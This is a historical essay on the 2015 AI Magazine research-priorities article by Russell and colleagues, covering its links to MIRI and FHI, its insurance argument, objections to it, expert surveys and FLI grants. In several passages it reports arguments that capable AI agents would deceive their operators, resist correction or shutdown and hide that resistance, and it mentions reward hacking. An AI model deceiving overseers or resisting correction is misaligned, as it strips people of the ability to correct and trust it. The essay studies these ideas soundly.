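Several of the problems are older than MIRI, which Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000. The papers on limited computing power date from 1987 and 1995, and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning dates from 1998. MIRI had argued that designers would need some way for machines to learn values, but the main method the article suggests is Russell's inverse reinforcement learning.

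Other researchers worked independently on related problems. Halpern and Rafael Pass studied agents that lose utility by thinking, and games in which players suspect that others may detect a change of plan before it happens. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published their model of an agent inside its environment, two years before Soares's report on the subject. Hibbard had been working on agents that would not corrupt their own rewards, and Yampolskiy on confining AI systems.

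MIRI's researchers also drew on earlier work. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of probabilities for logical sentences back to papers by Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. MIRI added a reason to treat these scattered questions as one subject, which was that the safety of a very capable system might depend on the answers. The article therefore draws on MIRI most for corrigibility and self-trust, where MIRI also supplied the problem in the form the article uses, and much less for limited computing power and containers.

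The choice of citations probably also made the section easier for AI researchers to accept. For the intelligence explosion, Russell and colleagues quote the AAAI panel and Horvitz's paper for Stanford, and cite I. J. Good, the philosopher David Chalmers and Bostrom. They cite Yudkowsky only as a co-author of two papers, although he had been writing about these problems for longer than anyone else at MIRI. They also leave out Dewey's own paper on value learning, so the omission of Yudkowsky's solo work need not have been a judgement on him.

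### The people involved

None of the five people who did most of the drafting worked at MIRI, which appears in the paper only through citations. One author, Dewey, held a fellowship at FHI on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, thanked for "major input", were contributors at FLI.

MIRI's direct link to the article was Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, who is one of 18 people Russell and colleagues thank by name for feedback. Most of the others had no connection with MIRI or FHI, including Horvitz, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. The list also includes Hibbard and Murray Shanahan, both of whom the article cites.

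*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* acknowledges the two institutes much more openly than the article does. It thanks Soares and MIRI for the agenda, Muehlhauser for a list of strategic research projects, and Bostrom for his "excellent and seminal" book. It also thanks the MIRIxOxford workshop, where a local group had analysed and expanded on MIRI's agenda. Soares and Yudkowsky are among those thanked for feedback. The article names MIRI once in its main text, in the passage on the intelligence explosion, and mentions FHI only in Dewey's biography.

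FLI continued to draw on MIRI's work. Mallah (2017) wrote a longer overview of the field for the institute and stated in a footnote that the overview "borrows heavily" from two MIRI agendas, FLI's earlier priorities document, and a review of concrete safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

### Stronger and weaker wording

Soares and Fallenstein start by claiming that, barring catastrophe, AI research will clearly one day produce agents at or above human level. They add that most goals would put a superintelligent agent "at odds with human interests" and give it reasons to deceive its operators, because it could use resources that people need.

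Russell and colleagues ask readers to accept much less. They write that if the chance of building such systems is "non-negligible", some research on their safety is worthwhile, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They introduce the argument about loss of control with "It has been argued that". In the long-term half, they don't discuss AI systems deceiving people, and they mention a threat to humanity only when quoting Horvitz, who asks whether such outcomes are possible.

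The survey is closer to MIRI in tone. It describes general AI and superintelligence as "a very real possibility" and compares our position with that of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share most of our genes and can plan and use tools, but they will survive only if we value their existence more than what we could gain by eliminating them. The survey also calls for developers to be able to detect the first moment an AI thinks of deceiving them.

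The compilers added these passages to the shorter text for readers who might apply for grants. The passages were not cut from the article to make it more respectable. The two documents show what FLI and its collaborators were willing to write for different readers at about the same time.

The changes between the January draft and the printed article are better evidence of revision. The draft ends with the hope that AI will remain robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests", which is Soares and Fallenstein's phrase. The printed conclusion omits the phrase. It instead reports that people have called the research agenda "anti-AI", "vigorously" contests that label, and adds that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial.

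This made the ending less like MIRI's writing, but not all the revisions softened the text. Both versions mention that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Only the later version adds that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours afterwards, which makes confident scepticism about AI look riskier. The later version also keeps the passage about aligning an AI's values with people's, so the idea remained after the phrase was removed.

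### Translation or dilution?

Russell and colleagues took problems from a small institute's technical reports and restated them as questions about verification, validity, security and control, which engineers already asked about ordinary software. A reader could then work on shutdown or value learning without believing that superintelligence was near, or even likely. Corrigibility lost little of its technical core in the restatement, and the value-learning passage improved because it gained a method people could try.

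The less favourable view is that the translation left out what made the problems urgent. Someone who read only the article might see corrigibility only as a desirable feature, like a good emergency brake. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a capable agent would by default have reasons to resist correction and to hide its resistance, so ordinary testing could fail when it mattered. If deception is left out, it is hard to see why developers could not test a system, find the fault and repair it.

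The article seems to have kept the substance of the problems while weakening the argument for working on them. The insurance comparison justifies spending something on safety research, but it does not establish how much to spend or why a problem such as logical uncertainty should come before better testing. MIRI had a reason for that priority, which readers could accept or reject. The article lists topics with little guidance on which matter most.

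However, the paper could not have presented MIRI's full argument as the common view of its contributors. Many of those who gave feedback worked on economics, law or conventional AI. A joint document probably required a weaker premise that all of them could accept.

### MIRI after 2015

MIRI soon widened its own programme. In July 2016 it announced that it would retitle the agenda "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein also changed the heading "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification".

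Jessica Taylor led the work on the second agenda. Her *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the agenda's main assumptions: future systems will probably resemble more powerful versions of current machine learning, and general AI may arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident that these were true but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention. The aim was to train a very capable system to carry out a limited task, such as building a million houses, with some human help.

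Taylor et al. list eight research areas and keep the first MIRI agenda's division between specifying values and tolerating errors. Several of the areas are close to topics that the 2015 article covered but the first agenda had neglected. One is how a classifier can detect that its training examples don't settle a new case. For example, a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs has no basis for deciding whether people would call a lion a cat.

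Taylor describes "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which the system keeps a set of models that have done well so far and asks a person whenever their predictions differ by more than a fixed amount. Suppose a delivery robot has three such models and the limit is 0.1. For an ordinary door, the models give probabilities of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 that it is a front door, so the robot goes ahead. For the hatch on a houseboat, they give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so the robot asks. If the set of models is small, the robot can very probably avoid serious mistakes without asking too often. But this guarantee requires one of the models to be correct and covers only very simple kinds of model, both of which Taylor considers serious limitations.

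MIRI largely set the second agenda aside in 2017, when most of the people working on it left or took leave. It then began a new line of research and announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed, in the sense that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main focus.

That verdict applied to the work MIRI had begun in 2017, not to the 2014 agenda. MIRI gave a more general verdict in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it called for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Its agent-foundations team left later that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published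 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

MIRI still considered its original problems real but had concluded that nobody would solve them soon enough, a judgement about the speed of two kinds of research. The AI companies that continue to employ alignment researchers evidently accept the problems but reject that judgement.

### The end of FHI

FHI's decline had more to do with its university than with its research. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and later decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, and Bostrom left the university. Some of its work had already moved elsewhere, including its Centre for the Governance of AI, which became an independent organisation in 2021.

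## What publication in AI Magazine changed

AI companies and universities now study many of the problems that FHI and MIRI described, although FHI has closed and MIRI no longer puts research first. The 2015 article presented those problems in a magazine for the whole profession, but its text seems to have mattered more than where it was printed. Most of the changes that people might credit to the article came after the January draft and before the magazine appeared.

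### The magazine and its readers

AI Magazine is a quarterly published by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. According to AI Magazine's *About the Journal*, AAAI sends it to all members, and most research libraries subscribe. The editors choose articles for their "appeal" to readers across the field and want little technical content. The author guidelines in AI Magazine's *Submissions* exclude long formulae and proofs, so the argument that two FairBots cooperate could not have appeared there in full. Both pages are undated, and the rules may have been different in 2015, but the article fits both descriptions well.

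According to the charity directory GreatNonprofits, AAAI had 3,806 members at the end of 2016, fewer than the number of people who had signed the open letter. Library and online readers would add to the magazine's audience, though nobody knows how many of them read this article.

It is also unclear how the magazine reviewed articles in 2015. Leake (2016), in *After Seventeen Years and 70 Issues*, his farewell editorial as editor-in-chief, thanks the reviewers and the editorial board, so some reviewing took place. His successor, Goel (2017), in *Expository AI Applications*, mentions a second round of reviewing to make articles less technical. In these editorials, neither editor says whether every article went to outside referees. Publication therefore shows that the editors thought the article would interest the field, but is poor evidence that experts had checked its arguments.

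AI Magazine doesn't generally publish work that has appeared elsewhere, although its guidelines let authors explain why their work should be an exception. If the same rule applied in 2015, the editors must have made an exception, because the January draft had been online for eleven months.

The issue, *AI Magazine* Vol. 36 No. 4, came out on 31 December 2015. The open letter appears on its first pages as a letter to the editor and refers readers to the article on page 105. According to the contents list, most of the issue is about technology that supports people's abilities, such as exoskeletons, rehabilitation robots and teaching software. A reader interested in exoskeletons could therefore come across the shutdown problem, which was much less likely with a MIRI technical report.

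The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, so someone who cared only about self-driving cars could sign it without accepting anything in the long-term half of the research priorities.

### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues had to interest readers who mostly did not expect superintelligence soon. They did this by asking for agreement on something much weaker. With its unstated steps filled in, their argument is:

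1. Some researchers aim to build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and success would have a major impact on society.
2. The probability that they will succeed in the foreseeable future is not negligible.
3. Research done now would make a good outcome more likely.
4. This research costs little compared with what is at stake.
5. Therefore some of it is worth paying for.

Russell and colleagues argue mainly for the second premise. They write that few researchers would claim with great confidence that the probability is negligible, "given the track record of such predictions". They cite Rutherford on nuclear energy and Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, six years before an American probe flew past Venus.

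Sceptics who are confident that success won't happen therefore bear the burden of proof. A reader who only thinks success is unlikely can still accept the conclusion, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because insurance pays after a fire and does nothing to prevent one. Safety research is more like a smoke alarm, which is worth buying only if it works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that researchers succeed, a 10% chance that success then causes a loss of $10 trillion, and a research programme that would remove 1% of that risk. The programme is worth

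0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $500 million

The research is worth $5 million if it removes only one part in 10,000 of the risk, and nothing if it removes none. The third premise therefore matters as much as the second, but Russell and colleagues give no general argument for it. They rely on the research topics looking useful.

### Objections and replies

Rutherford and Woolley are selected examples. The history of AI also has plenty of predictions that were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. A list of only such failed predictions could make AI look permanently out of reach.

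This criticism of the examples is fair, but it only slightly weakens the premise. Experts have been wrong both when they promised a technology and when they called one impossible. This suggests that they predict technology badly, which is a reason not to be certain of either success or failure. The examples would be inadequate if Russell and colleagues had used them to argue that success was likely.

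Another objection is that the argument could justify any expense, however small the probability, if the stakes are high enough. A stranger who promises you a trillion dollars tomorrow for your wallet today is almost certainly lying, but the payoff is so large that even a tiny chance he is honest may make the offer look good. Russell and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking for a "modest" investment and a probability that is more than negligible. They don't say where "negligible" ends, so readers can't use the argument to decide borderline cases.

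There was some evidence that the probability was well above that limit. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cites a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do the work of most human professions within ten years. GiveWell did not check these estimates and was unsure how much weight to give them.

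The most serious objection is that early research might be useless. Andrew Ng, who had written the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms with Russell, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell later replied that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

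GiveWell put the objection more carefully. If the largest risks were decades away, other people might do the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand, and their work would make the early efforts redundant. It gave several replies:

- The risks might arrive sooner than expected.
- A mature research field takes years to build, so it has to start before anyone needs it.
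- Early decisions about what the field studies could still have effects decades later.
- Some of the research would also help with nearer problems.

The second and third replies are better arguments for training researchers than for pursuing any particular theorem. A student who spent 2016 on utility indifference might never use it again but could still become a good safety researcher. The fourth reply is stronger for some topics than for others. Learning what people want from their behaviour is useful in many products, while logical uncertainty had no obvious short-term use.

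GiveWell also noted that useful non-agent systems might come first and change the problem before anyone built the kind of agent the arguments describe. This was a good point, since language models began as programs that predict text and companies later turned them into agents. The problems remained, but developers encountered them in systems that already understood instructions in ordinary language.

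GiveWell considered the worry that this research would lead to premature regulation, and guessed that technical work was more likely to reduce demand for regulation because the public would see that researchers were taking the risks seriously. That guess looks doubtful now that AI companies have asked for regulation themselves, though it is hard to say how much safety research influenced them.

### The AAAI panel and the Stanford study

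Russell and colleagues also presented their document as a continuation of earlier work in the profession, mainly the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of 2008–09. The panel's subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, and Control" reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave.

This source was ideal for an article meant to win sceptics' support for research, because the readers' own society had convened a group that doubted the most dramatic prediction but still recommended research.

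However, the panel's recommendation is narrower than the article's agenda. It supports the section on verification fairly directly but hardly supports the section on corrigibility, because someone might want better methods for verifying air-traffic software without believing that an AI would ever avoid being switched off.

The other precedent was Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project on how AI affects people's lives. Its founding document lists loss of control as an area of study. The passage that Russell and colleagues quote is mostly questions, including whether loss of control is possible and what research would help. This precedent made it acceptable for a scientist to ask those questions, but it did not support any particular answer.

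The two precedents were also not independent. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and former AAAI president, co-chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University and wrote the Stanford document. Both men signed the open letter and gave feedback on the article. The same few people were behind the panel, the university study and the letter, which an outsider might count as three separate endorsements.

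### Did it make the problems respectable?

GiveWell judged that mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to the risks of advanced AI before the open letter. By the end of 2015, senior researchers could discuss those risks much more easily. The timing suggests that the printed article contributed little to this change.

On 26 January 2015, two weeks after FLI announced the letter, Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz published a post titled *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than to fact, but they also wanted more work on the risks of relying on AI. They expressed the same doubt and concern that October in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, a journal read throughout computing. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* quotes them as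 saying that researchers must keep investigating loss of control even if they judge the risks "very small and far in the future".

The heads of the profession made this argument, which is close to the insurance argument, more than two months before AI Magazine printed the original.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | FLI holds its conference and releases the open letter and the draft |
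| July 2015 | FLI announces its research grants |
| October 2015 | Dietterich and Horvitz's article appears in Communications of the ACM |
| December 2015 | AI Magazine prints the letter and the article |
| February 2016 | A free copy of the article appears on a preprint server |

The letter's list of signatories is also weaker evidence of respectability than it looks. GiveWell was unsure how many of them thought they were endorsing research on loss of control. It reasoned that if they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they didn't, people well placed to examine the issue were not examining it, which was also a reason to invest. Because either answer would have supported investing, the list can't be strong evidence for doing so.

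Publishing the article may have helped in a smaller way, by letting junior researchers tell a supervisor or grant committee that AAAI's own magazine had covered these problems. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. After becoming editor, Goel set out five goals in *Rethinking AI Magazine* (2016), one of which was to make the magazine a primary forum for debate about the social, ethical and philosophical sides of AI. He had consulted at least sixty AI scientists and did not mention the research priorities article as a reason.

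### A source to cite

Before 2015, an author mentioning these problems could cite Bostrom's book, a MIRI report or scattered conference papers. The article provided a short, general source from a recognised publication, with a well-known first author.

In June 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the most influential agendas in the field. *Concrete Problems* lists the AI Magazine article among previous calls for safety research and describes its discussion of accidents as brief. It covers five problems itself: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervision too expensive to provide often, dangerous exploration, and inputs unlike the training data.

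Two of the five problems are close to topics in the long-term half of the article. Reward hacking corresponds to the problem of agents that control their own reward signals, and handling unfamiliar inputs corresponds to the question of whether learned concepts generalise. The article had invited experiments without describing any in detail, but Amodei and colleagues restated the problems as experiments on existing machine-learning systems, using examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

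*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also can't be traced to AI Magazine alone. Amodei and one of his co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt, were already advising GiveWell in August 2015, and the research areas they recommended included value learning and systems that stay reliable when their circumstances change. They had read the January document or knew people who had helped with it, and Steinhardt had signed the letter.

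Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, followed in 2020. It examines 29 research areas, including corrigibility, preference learning and formal verification, three topics that also appear in the 2015 article. It groups the areas by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. With one person and one system, the main question is whether the system does what that person wants. With many of each, even systems that do what their owners want can produce an outcome that nobody wanted, as when rival companies' trading programs crash a market together. The 2015 article has a clause on correlated behaviour but no comparable account of this danger.

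Researchers who need a definition or a proof tend to cite the original source. The corrigibility work described earlier responds to Soares and colleagues, and work on learning rewards builds on Ng and Russell. The article is mostly useful as a citation in an introduction, to show that researchers consider the subject important. Its total citation count would therefore exaggerate its influence on the long-term problems, as would the inclusion of papers that cite it on jobs, liability or autonomous weapons.

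### What AI researchers made of the long-term half

If publication in the magazine had persuaded a new audience, one would expect to see the change among AAAI's members. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the society's 193 Fellows when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and 80 answered.

| When Fellows expected superintelligence | Share of answers |
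|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni concluded that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that the poll had asked only about timing. A person can expect something to take thirty years and still think it dangerous. Three quarters of the Fellows who answered expected superintelligence at some point, and under the insurance argument that expectation would be enough to justify research.

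In the same year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked a better question in a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some of them read a passage by Russell arguing that a capable system with a badly specified goal could cause serious harm. About 70% of these researchers called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

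These answers match the article's argument, which gave readers reasons to agree that the problems were real but few reasons to put them first. However, the passage came from something Russell wrote in 2014, not from the article, so the survey can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind.

In 2017, AI Magazine published an indirect reply, Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave several reasons to doubt that machines would improve themselves without limit. He argued that thinking faster is not the same as thinking better, since a dog with a faster brain would still be unlikely to play chess. He added that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and that some problems are so hard that extra computing power barely helps.

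Walsh's criticism applies to only one entry in the article's long-term agenda, the intelligence explosion. A system could resist shutdown or learn the wrong values without one. Walsh did not deny that AI could do harm, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) records that he and Russell had worked with FLI on another open letter, about autonomous weapons.

Etzioni, Walsh and Yann LeCun, all prominent critics of fears about superintelligence, are among the early signatories printed with the letter from Russell and colleagues. They signed sincerely, since the letter asked for research they supported. But their signatures show why the profession's judgment of the long-term half can't be inferred from a long list of names.

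### The money

Funding is the easiest of the four possible effects to trace. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and FLI's call for proposals listed topics under the document's headings of verification, validity, security and control. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million.

On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced awards to 37 teams. The annual report gives the total as $7 million, while FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. FLI had planned to spend about $6 million in this round, but Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than FLI could afford. About one applicant in eight received a grant, and the awards came to roughly 7% of the money requested.

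Some of the grants went directly to the article's long-term problems:

- Russell received about $340,000 for work on value alignment.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for the agenda that the article cites.
- Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest grant, for work on teaching AI systems human values through humanlike concepts.

These three total about $610,000, just under 9% of $7 million. Other awards also belonged to the long-term half. The Swiss institute IDSIA received one for work on self-improving systems, and its applicants doubted that formal proof was the right way to keep such systems safe. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy.

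The sums were small for the individual institutes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the program would fund teams for up to three years. Spread over three years, MIRI's $250,000 comes to about $83,000 a year, roughly 7% of its 2014 revenue of $1.24 million. The money probably mattered more to university researchers, who could now pay students to work on safety.

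All of this happened before AI Magazine printed the article. The January document shaped FLI's call for proposals, and the grants led to papers that cite the article, such as the work on FairBots with limited computing time. But Musk's donation made the programme possible, and FLI could have written a similar call without publishing the document in a magazine.

### Other explanations

Even the January document's influence may be overstated. *Superintelligence* had been out since July 2014 and argued for the risks at much greater length. GiveWell recommended it as the most detailed argument available. Readers who took up corrigibility in 2016 could have learned about it from the book's discussion of control or from MIRI's reports.

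Progress in machine learning also made the subject harder to dismiss. Horvitz's *AI People and Society* attributes the growing excitement about AI to surprising jumps in the accuracy of deep learning, and adds that some people feared superintelligence. In March 2016, less than three months after the article came out, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. For researchers who became worried that spring, the match was a more vivid reason than the article.

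More recent critics emphasise organisation and money. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in a 2024 study of how AI safety became a field, describe online forums, careers advice, prize competitions and a few wealthy donors. In their account, researchers entered the field largely through a community that supported them and shared its assumptions with them. The events of 2015 fit this account well, because the conference, the letter and the grants all came from one organisation within six months.

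The explanations are compatible, and the article had a part in most of them. The free version on FLI's website turned Bostrom's and MIRI's arguments into topics that a university group could put in a grant application, at a time when money had just become available. At best, the printed version gave the topics a permanent place in the profession's literature, which helped people who needed a respectable source but probably persuaded few readers by itself.
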